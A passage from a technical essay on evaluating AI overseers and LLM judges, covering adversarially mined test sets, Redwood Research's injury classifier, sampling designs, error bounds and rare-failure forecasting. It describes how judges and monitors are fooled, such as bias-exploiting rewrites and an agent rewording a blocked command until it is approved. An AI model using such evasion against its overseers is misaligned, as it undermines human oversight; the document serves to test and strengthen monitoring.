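The search starts from a list of seven known biases. A second model, the "teacher", rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a feature that exploits one of these biases, with instructions to keep the answer wrong. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong one, the system prompts it to justify that choice further, and the teacher looks through the explanation for biases not yet on the list. To test a candidate bias, the teacher adds the matching feature to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's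 error rate goes up, the bias joins the list, and the search repeats for up to four rounds.

In seven fairly small judges, the search found 14 to 48 biases each, which raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Some of these biases are probably noise, because the search accepted any candidate that raised the error rate at all. For example, it accepted "moral licensing" for one judge because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, but that judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round.

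The names of the biases also deserve some caution. In a test on another benchmark, rewritten answers raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut those answers to about the length of the originals. The cuts also removed some of the added material, so the test can't show how much of the effect was due to length alone.

Lai and colleagues then used ten of the biases to build JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten altered versions of each of the 620 pairs in the full JudgeBench and had Qwen3-32B judge each of the 6,200 versions twice, once with the answers in each order. It was wrong both times on 1,341 of them. Four researchers reviewed these and removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, which left 1,178. The table gives the error rates of five other judges on this set, where random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

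| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| **Average** | **27.4%** | **53.2%** |

This design avoids some of the problems that Phang and colleagues found. None of the five judges belongs to the filter model's family, so none scores worse because the cases were selected to fool it. The reviewers also agreed closely about the labels, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. On code and open-ended questions, however, they cross-checked their judgments against the consensus of three models, two of which, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, are also in the table. If either model shares a mistake with the labels, its score will be too good. And because Qwen3-32B was the only filter model, the set leaves out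 cases that fool other judges but not Qwen3-32B.

Reporting a judge's error rates with and without the added features helps readers tell whether those features misled the judge or it was already poor. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise reports each judge's accuracy on unaltered data alongside its susceptibility to 12 biases.

Rankings were also much more stable than in the 2021 experiments. In the table, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places, and they had been less than a point apart. Li and colleagues' seven judges ranked identically on both sets when scored by the share of pairs each judged correctly in both orders. One likely reason is that the judges' scores remained far apart, unlike those of the models that filtering had pushed close to chance.

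The harder set also separated two models that had scored about the same on the original. On a 350-pair version of JudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in both orders on 68.3% of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 66.4%. On JudgeBench-Pro, their scores were 34.5% and 15.6%. A developer who saw only the first result might have chosen Haiku because it is cheaper, without knowing how much more easily it is misled.

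### A filter that people could still fool

An overseer can have almost no failures on ordinary inputs and still be easy to fool. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, demonstrated this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), when they tried to build a filter that would almost never miss. They chose a task in which failures would do no real harm. A language model continued a story, and the filter, a classifier, was meant to block any continuation in which a character got hurt.

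The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. Contractors then wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, and another language model paraphrased them to produce more. Later, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the failures found so far.

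The final classifier had a very strict threshold and blocked any passage that it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, because the story model could generate another passage whenever one was blocked. A coding agent would be much harder to run under an overseer that blocked a quarter of its harmless actions.

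On 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, each classifier missed only two or three. The original classifier, which had never trained on the contractors' passages, and the final one both missed two, so this test could not show whether the extra training had helped. Contractors did take longer to fool the final classifier. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes on average, compared with 13 for the original. Without it, they needed 44 minutes, compared with 20.

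Ziegler and colleagues also tested every classifier on the passages that had fooled each of the others. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as well, so the training had apparently removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

Four months later, Redwood Research qualified these results in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), saying that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. Training on the contractors' passages had not reduced the failure rate on random inputs or removed the worst failures. In about 40 minutes, one team member used the tool to construct a passage with an explicit, violent death that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury,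 which was low enough to pass.

Most of the contractors' passages were borderline, such as a vague reference to an injury from the day before. Their instructions were to get the classifier's score as low as possible, not to find the most serious failure. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it, since the researchers updated the classifier only once during the last stage. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of these passages. If so, the doubled search times are weak evidence of how it would handle a new tactic.

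### What a mined error rate means

The final classifier missed 0.08% of injuries in ordinary passages and 100% of those in the passages that contractors had written to fool it. Only the first figure estimates how often it would miss an injury in ordinary use. Like average accuracy, each figure is a sum over slices, but the slices have different shares in the two sets. Let p(x) be the share of real cases that are of kind x, and q(x) their share of the mined set. To estimate the error rate in use from the mined set, a tester would have to weight each mined case by p(x) / q(x). But nobody knows how likely a contractor was to think of a particular passage, so q(x) is unknown. For a strangely worded passage that no story would contain, p(x) may be practically zero. The mined rate also isn't an upper limit on the error rate in use, because an overseer may do well on cases mined against another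 model and badly on a slice that nobody searched.

A filtered set can still give the overseer's error rate in use if the original pool was a random sample of real traffic. If a tester labels 10,000 random actions and keeps the 100 that the overseer gets wrong, the overseer's error rate is 100% on the kept cases, but the tester still knows that it is about 1% in use. JudgeBench-Pro can't provide such a figure, because its pool consisted of answers that a model had rewritten. Of the 6,200 altered pairs, 1,178 (19%) ended up in the set, which measures how well the rewriting worked against Qwen3-32B.

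A mined set shows that failures exist, and one confirmed case refutes a claim that an overseer never approves a certain kind of action. With a record of the search, the set also shows how hard failures are to find. Suppose that people using a tool find failures in Redwood's classifier at random moments, on average once every 26 minutes. They would find none in two hours only about 1% of the time (e^(−120/26)). If the same people searched a new overseer for two hours with the same tool and found nothing, the new overseer would probably be harder to fool than Redwood's classifier. Without the tool, the average was 44 minutes per failure, so an empty two-hour search would happen 6.5% of the time and would be weaker evidence.

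For ordinary requests, a tester needs to know how often the overseer makes errors. The difficulty of finding a failure matters more if an attacker is looking for a gap, or if an agent keeps rewording a blocked command until the overseer approves it. A failure may never appear in 100,000 ordinary cases, but that offers little protection if someone can find it in 26 minutes.

### Rules for mining and reporting

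Testers should search for mistakes made by several models from different families and record which model got each case wrong. They can then score each overseer only on cases found using the other models, because its error rate on its own cases is automatically 100%. If every candidate overseer has to be used in the search, each should get the same amount of search time. Experts should confirm the labels before any case counts as a failure.

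Some mined cases should remain hidden from the developer, ideally along with everything else their writers produced. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' cases for the test set. A RoBERTa model not trained on any Adversarial NLI data scored 31% on both the whole test set and those writers' cases. After training on the other writers' work, it scored 53.7% on the whole set but 49.7% on the reserved writers' cases. Nie and colleagues consider this small difference negligible, but it suggests that the model had partly learned the other writers' habits. People from outside the company, such as a red team that attacks a deployed permission checker, can supply cases that the developer's own searchers would not think of.

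A mined set goes out of date once a developer trains on failures like those in it. When RoBERTa trained on the first round of Adversarial NLI, its score on that round's test set rose from 54.0% to 68.7%. Writers then wrote new examples to fool the retrained model, and it scored 19.3% on the resulting test set. Old sets can still be used to check that past failures haven't come back, but to find out whether an overseer has become harder to fool, the tester needs to search the current version for new failures.

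A report should give the search effort along with the number of failures. For example, it might state that six people spent 40 hours with a rewriting tool and found 12 confirmed misses, three of them irreversible deletions. It should also give the number of attempts and the overseer's threshold. While collecting training data, Redwood's contractors could submit any passage that scored below 5%, but the finished filter blocked anything above about 0.2%, so it would have blocked many of those passages. Searchers should test the overseer at the threshold it will have in deployment, and they should be rewarded for finding serious failures as well as for finding failures quickly.

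The tester should also look for what the mined cases have in common. If several of the 12 misses involve commands that run a script from another file, the tester can treat such commands as a slice, draw a random sample of them from real traffic, and measure how often the overseer gets them wrong.

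## Sampling the slices and bounding their error rates

Suppose 1% of a coding agent's commands run a script from another file. If a tester labels 1,000 random commands, only about 10 will run a script. If the overseer gets 4 of those 10 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on script commands is 12% to 74%. A larger random sample narrows that range slowly, because 99 of every 100 extra labels go to other commands.

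### Sampling each slice separately

In stratified sampling, the tester sorts all the traffic into slices and labels a random sample of a chosen size from each one. The slices must be based on properties that the tester can see before labelling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives subject area, subgroup and the model's confidence as examples. The tester can also sort commands by whether they run a script, because a program can detect that, but not by whether they are harmful, because someone has to label them to find out.

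A slice's error rate is the number of errors found in it divided by the number of its cases the tester labelled. As with accuracy, the overall error rate is the sum of each slice's rate multiplied by its share of all the traffic. The shares in the sample can't be used because the tester chose them. In this example, 200 of the 1,000 cases the tester labels are script commands.

| Slice | Share of traffic | Labels | Errors found | Slice error rate | Share × error rate |
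|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other commands | 99% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.495% |
| Script commands | 1% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.400% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **1,000** | **84** | | **0.895%** |

The average accuracy is therefore 99.1%. A tester who forgot the weights would divide 84 errors by 1,000 labels and report an error rate of 8.4%.

Weighting each case individually gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100,000 commands. The tester labelled 200 of the 1,000 script commands, so each represents 5, and 800 of the 99,000 others, so each represents about 124. The 80 errors found among the script commands and the 4 among the others therefore represent 80 × 5 + 4 × 123.75 = 895 errors in total. This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each labelled result by the probability of selecting that case.

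Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested stratified sampling on image classifiers. They grouped images by the estimated probability that the classifier was right. For the same precision, this needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on one data set and about a fifth as many on another, but saved nothing on a third. The saving is largest when the cases within each group mostly have the same result.

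### The best allocation for the average

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of labels so that the estimate of the average is as precise as possible. Each slice gets labels in proportion to

slice share × √(e × (1 − e))

where e is the slice's error rate. The square root measures how much the results vary within the slice. For the other commands the product is 0.99 × 0.0705 = 0.0698, and for script commands it is 0.01 × 0.490 = 0.0049. Script commands get 0.0049 / 0.0747 = 6.6% of the labels, or 66 of 1,000, although they account for almost half of the overseer's errors.

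The table compares this with other ways to divide the labels. The margins are approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| Labels for other / script commands | Margin on overall error rate | Margin on script error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 990 / 10 (in proportion to traffic) | ±0.53 | ±30 |
| 934 / 66 (Neyman) | ±0.46 | ±12 |
| 800 / 200 | ±0.49 | ±7 |
| 500 / 500 | ±0.61 | ±4 |

Increasing the script labels from 66 to 200 makes the average only slightly less precise and shrinks the margin of error on the script slice by more than 40%. A tester who wants both figures can therefore give a rare slice several times its Neyman share without making the average much less precise.

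The conflict comes from the choice of goal. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both proportional and Neyman allocation from one rule. With a fixed total number of labels, a sum of terms a / n is smallest when each n is proportional to √a, where n is the number of labels given to a slice. For the variance of the average, a is the square of the slice's share times e(1 − e), where e is the slice's error rate. If the tester cares equally about each slice's error rate, the share drops out of a, and the rule gives 874 of the 1,000 labels to script commands.

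A compromise between precision on the total and precision on each slice does not always help the weakest slice. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimates a dollar total from administrative texts, along with figures for single years. With 100 labelled texts, the best allocation for the total gave a relative error of 5.6% on the total and 10.9% on the worst year. An allocation that also took the single years into account gave 6.0% and 9.9%. With 200 texts, the same compromise made the total less precise without improving the estimate for the worst year.

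Neyman allocation may also be the wrong choice when the goal is to make a decision rather than estimate a quantity. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that it can neglect the prompts that most limit how quickly evidence accumulates for accepting an update.

The tester also has to guess the error rates before allocating the labels. Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the guesses were poor. On one data set, it gave too few labels to images the classifier was confident about, even though the results for those images varied considerably. A small pilot sample gives better guesses, and a minimum number of labels for every slice limits the damage if the guesses are still wrong.

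### What a clean sample shows

The usual 95% margin, ±1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n), is unreliable when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, the margin is zero, as though the overseer could never err. The margin can still be unreliable when the sample contains a few errors. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated testing accurate classifiers on fewer than 50 cases. Some 95% intervals contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

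The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids this. Its upper confidence bound is the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. With no errors in n independent cases, the bound u solves

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, u is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

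Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact method to tests of AI models. If none of 520 harmful prompts gets a harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 cases with no errors. With one error, the required sample rises to about 4,740 cases, and with two, to about 6,300.

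A good overseer can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it will get through 2,995 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it will do so 74% of the time. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* criticises a similar test that lawyers use to check whether a search has found enough of the relevant documents. In his example, the search has to find 70% of them, but it will usually fail a test that allows no misses in the sample unless it finds more than 94%. The result can also depend on how a reviewer labels a single borderline document. A tester who can collect a larger sample should plan to allow a few errors.

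For a miss rate, n counts only harmful cases. At a base rate of 1%, a tester would have to label about 300,000 random actions to find 3,000 harmful ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, only one in a thousand was both harmful and irreversible, so the same test on that slice would require labeling about three million actions. To set bounds far below this range, testers have to extrapolate from other evidence.

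The rule applies separately to each slice. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, gives patients' age groups as an example of slices. If an overseer misses none of 3,000 harmful actions, of which 60 are irreversible deletions, the bound on its miss rate is 0.1% for harmful actions overall but about 5% for the deletions. A tester who bounds many slices at once needs a higher confidence level for each.

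### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Testers often run one scenario many times, because models can respond differently on each run. But an overseer that judged a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so another run adds less information than a new scenario would. A common adjustment is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

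where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran prompts about 20 times each to find out which people language models mention. With ρ = 0.258, its 2,400 responses were worth only 407 independent ones. Runs can be even more alike. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, had 6,750 runs of 225 scenarios per model, with very little variation between runs of the same scenario. Treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

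Suppose an overseer makes no errors in 3,000 runs, 30 on each of 100 scenarios. If the runs were independent, the bound on its error rate would be 0.1%. With ρ = 0.258, the effective sample size is 354, which gives a bound of 3/354, or about 0.8%. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size this way, because the exact method needs a whole number of independent trials. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Here it gives a bound of about 0.4%. The tester can avoid assumptions about ρ by counting only the 100 scenarios, which gives a bound of 3%.

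A tester can't estimate ρ from a run without errors, because every result is the same. The tester has to use other data, such as results from an earlier version of the overseer that made some errors, and should estimate ρ separately for harmful and acceptable cases. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, mixing the two makes an accurate judge's verdicts look highly correlated, simply because it accepts nearly all correct responses and rejects nearly all incorrect ones.

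Different scenarios can also be related, such as when they come from one template or code repository. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such groups, which add the observed correlations within each group to the usual error. If an attacker tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Reports should count errors and cases in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that led to a harmful response is therefore 0.33% to 3.09%, but the figures can't be used to estimate how often a user would see one.

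### Auditing what the overseer approved

Reviewing only the actions an overseer blocked will uncover false alarms but no misses. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias, when the patients who get a definitive diagnosis are mostly those who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

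Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Weighting for these rates gives 50 / 0.75 = 67 detected cancers and 5 / 0.1 = 50 missed ones, so the scan detected about 57% of all cancers. This estimate is unstable because each missed cancer in the sample stands for ten. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%, and with only one it would have been 87%.

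Overseer B from the first section shows how hard it is to find misses in approved traffic. It blocked 240 of 10,000 actions, 90 of them harmful, and approved 9,760, of which 10 were harmful. In general,

harmful share of approvals = (base rate × miss rate) / share of actions approved

B misses 10% of harmful actions, but these misses make up only 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.976, or about 0.1%, of its approvals. A tester who audits 1,000 random approvals has a 34% chance of finding no misses. If the tester finds none, the 95% upper confidence bound is still 27 misses among all the approvals, which would mean a miss rate of 23%.

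The tester can get a more precise estimate by auditing suspicious approvals more often, as long as every approval has a known chance of selection. Suppose a simple program marks 760 of the approvals as risky, including 8 of the 10 misses. The tester audits half of these and 620 of the other 9,000. Each miss found in the risky group then counts as 2, and each miss found in the rest counts as about 14.5. With the same 1,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 9 to about 6. If the tester audited only the risky group, the estimate would leave out the other 2 misses.

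A pilot audit can show where the remaining labels should go. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a pilot on 350 LinkedIn records that a language model had labelled. The pilot found 62 misses and 8 false positives, or an estimated 22 misses for every false positive after weighting. The second round of labels therefore went to records that the model had not flagged. Under a different labelling rule, misses and false positives were more evenly balanced, so both flagged and unflagged records received labels.

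People who audit only approvals may get used to marking everything acceptable, much as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands more often late in a session. Dimm warns of this tendency in document review and recommends mixing samples with different proportions of relevant documents before anyone reviews them. Someone testing an overseer can put the actions it blocked in the same queue as those it approved and hide its verdicts from the auditors.

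### Reusing a judge's error rates for another agent

A new audit for every agent is expensive, so developers may measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows how this can go wrong. In its setting, a judge reads the record of an agent's session and marks the task as a success or a failure. The developer then corrects each agent's success rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the judge's error rates on one set of hand-labelled sessions.

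The correction fails if the judge identifies one agent's successes or failures more reliably than another's. This can happen even if the agents' identities are hidden from it. For example, the judge may be less accurate on long sessions, and some agents produce more of those than others.

Let θ be an agent's true success rate, and let s and t be the shares of its successes and failures that the judge recognises. If s₀ and t₀ are the same shares in the hand-labelled set, the error in the corrected success rate is

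[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose the judge recognised 90% of both successes and failures in the hand-labelled set. A new agent succeeds on half its tasks but has longer sessions, and the judge recognises only 60% of its successes, though still 90% of its failures. The error in the corrected success rate is 0.5 × (−0.3) / 0.8 = −0.19, so the estimate is 31% instead of 50%. A weaker agent with shorter sessions could easily rank above it.

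Real judges seem to vary this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and it does not show that length itself causes the drop. Calling the judge several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably fix the problem, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of session, the vote will be wrong even more often.

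An overseer that approves actions has the same problem. If one agent's harmful commands are mostly obvious deletions, the overseer's miss rate on them does not predict its miss rate on another agent's subtler ones.

One possible solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of session. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's sessions were of a kind with enough labelled examples. With 4,800 labels, 80% were, but the estimated success rate was still wrong by 7.7 percentage points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own sessions reduced the average error to about 2 points.

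Their audit protocol has five steps:

1. Fix the version of the agent and the set of tasks, and run the judge on every session.
2. Select some sessions at random for people to label. Each session has a known probability of selection, which never falls below a set minimum.
3. Train a model to predict the human label from the judge's verdict and features such as length. Predict each session's label with a model that did not train on it.
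4. Average the predictions over all sessions. For each session with a human label, add the difference between the label and the prediction, divided by the probability of selection, before taking the average.
5. Use the first labels to find where the predictions are least certain, and select more of those sessions in a second round.

For example, suppose the judge's predictions average 80% success, but the human labels for a random tenth of the sessions average 6 points below the predictions for those same sessions. The estimate is then 74%. If the human labels are correct, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

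In a simulation with four agents, the reused correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. The audit's bias stayed below 0.3 points, and its intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. These results come from partly synthetic data, and the protocol still needs to be tested with live agents and judges.

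The second round in step 5 uses Neyman allocation with a minimum, which aims for a precise estimate of the average and can give a rare slice too few labels. It also makes that estimate only slightly more precise. In another simulation, selecting every session with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. A tester who needs tail figures can therefore set the number of labels for each important slice directly.

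### Checking the results as they arrive

A tester may check the results every day and stop once the interval looks good enough. Ordinary intervals don't account for repeated checks, each of which is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the usual 95% interval after each of 3,000 sessions. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check. It did so in 99.5% of their simulated audits.

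A confidence sequence works like a series of bets against each possible value. Suppose a tester labels every case and wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1, adds 0.5% of the current stake after each correct verdict and subtracts 49.5% after each error. If the true error rate is 1%, the expected change is 0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 49.5% = 0, and if the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. A stake that cannot grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the stake reaches 20, the tester can rule out a rate of 1% or more, however many times they have checked.

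An overseer that makes no errors reaches 20 after 601 cases, about twice the 299 that the rule of three requires for a sample size fixed in advance. However, one error delays the result by only about 138 cases, while a test that allows no errors would fail the overseer. Ameur and colleagues bet in both directions to get an interval, and use the weighted estimates from their audit in place of complete labels. Their intervals were wider than the usual ones because they allow sampling to stop at any time.

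A tester who can decide in advance when to check the results can use a simpler method, such as Dimm's test. The tester examines up to 400 relevant documents, checking the results after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, with limits for accepting or rejecting the search at each check. After 25 documents, the tester accepts the search if it found at least 24 of them and rejects it if it found 14 or fewer. The limits keep the chance of a wrong decision to 2.5% or less when the search finds under 70% or over 80% of all relevant documents. For a search that finds 90%, the test requires about 50 documents on average instead of 400.

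A confidence sequence also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the audit. If the developer updates the agent or the overseer, the tester has to start a new sequence.

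## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million harmful test cases without a miss to show that an overseer misses fewer than one harmful action in a million. Few testers could collect that many cases, let alone label them. Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same problem decades ago. Researchers have since developed ways to estimate very small probabilities for language models, but these methods depend on assumptions that a direct test doesn't need.

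### The limit of direct testing

Regulators commonly ask that a critical system on a passenger aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. It is difficult to show that a system meets the requirement.

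Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to observe rare failures by testing. If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the test enough. Extrapolating from the first few bugs in one program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

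Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit through Bayesian statistics. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. The same reasoning applies approximately to verdicts. After 3,000 harmful actions without a miss, there is an even chance of a miss in the next 3,000 and a 0.3% chance of no miss in the next million.

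An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but needs a reason for that opinion. A developer might point out that the last ten overseers built the same way all met the target. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11/12, or 92%, chance of meeting it too, which is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a million. Fixing a system or retraining an overseer also weakens earlier evidence, because either change can introduce a new fault.

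In one respect, overseers are easier to test than flight software, because a test can present harmful actions much faster than they occur in use. A flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second. An overseer may see a harmful action only once a day, but a tester can run the overseer on thousands of stored cases in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. They also noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Testing an overseer is therefore limited mainly by the number of harmful cases with reliable labels.

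### What the newer methods estimate

Most of the methods for language models estimate how often a model misbehaves. They do not estimate how often its overseer fails to notice. The two are related by

chance of an unnoticed harm = chance of a harmful output × miss rate on those outputs

The second factor has to be the miss rate on the harmful outputs that this model produces. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 actions, and its overseer misses 1% of the harmful actions on a benchmark. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one unnoticed harmful action per million actions. But if the agent goes wrong mostly in long, confusing sessions, where the overseer misses 60% of harmful actions, the true figure would be closer to 60 per million.

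Multiplying the error rates of several judges goes wrong in the same way, and Butler and Finelli show with a software example that testing may not reveal the mistake. Suppose three versions of a program vote on every output, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed the versions failed independently would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

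A tester can estimate the chance of an unnoticed harm by counting only outputs that are harmful and that the overseer approves. A second judge must decide what is harmful, because an overseer doing both jobs would never approve an output it had called harmful, and the estimate would be zero. The tester also needs prompts or tasks that represent real use, because several of the methods estimate the risk for only one prompt at a time.

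### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply with the same request on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This gives the tester a number for every query, even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour. The forecast takes four steps:

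1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to ln n, where one query in n scores at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

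The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts the elicitation probability at 10⁻⁶ or higher for one query in 100 and at 10⁻⁴ or higher for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

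Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for the simpler method.

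They also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were better with larger tests, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. It also depends heavily on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. In principle, a tester could apply the method to an overseer by measuring the probability that the overseer approves each of 1,000 harmful actions. The tester would still need 1,000 harmful actions typical of deployment, and a new kind of attack would invalidate the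 forecast.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The tester builds an unsafe version of the model, called the proposal, and samples from that. If p(x) is the probability that the real model produces output x, q(x) the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k samples is

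(1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight. An output that the proposal produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth.

Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a database during a task. It does so with a direct command in 2 of every 100,000 runs and through a script in 8. The table treats each kind of deletion as a single output and compares two proposals.

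| | Real agent | Proposal 1 | Weight | Proposal 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Script | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

In 500 runs of the real agent, a tester would see no deletion 95% of the time. In 500 runs of proposal 1, the tester would expect 200 direct deletions and 50 through scripts. Those counts give an estimate of (200 × 0.00005 + 50 × 0.0008) / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

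Proposal 2 also deletes the database in half its runs, but almost never through a script. In 99.5% of tests, the tester sees about 250 direct deletions and no scripts, and the estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a script appears and adds 8/500 to the estimate, making it about 160 times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but a tester who runs it once will nearly always get an estimate that is too low, and the 250 equal weights will make it look precise.

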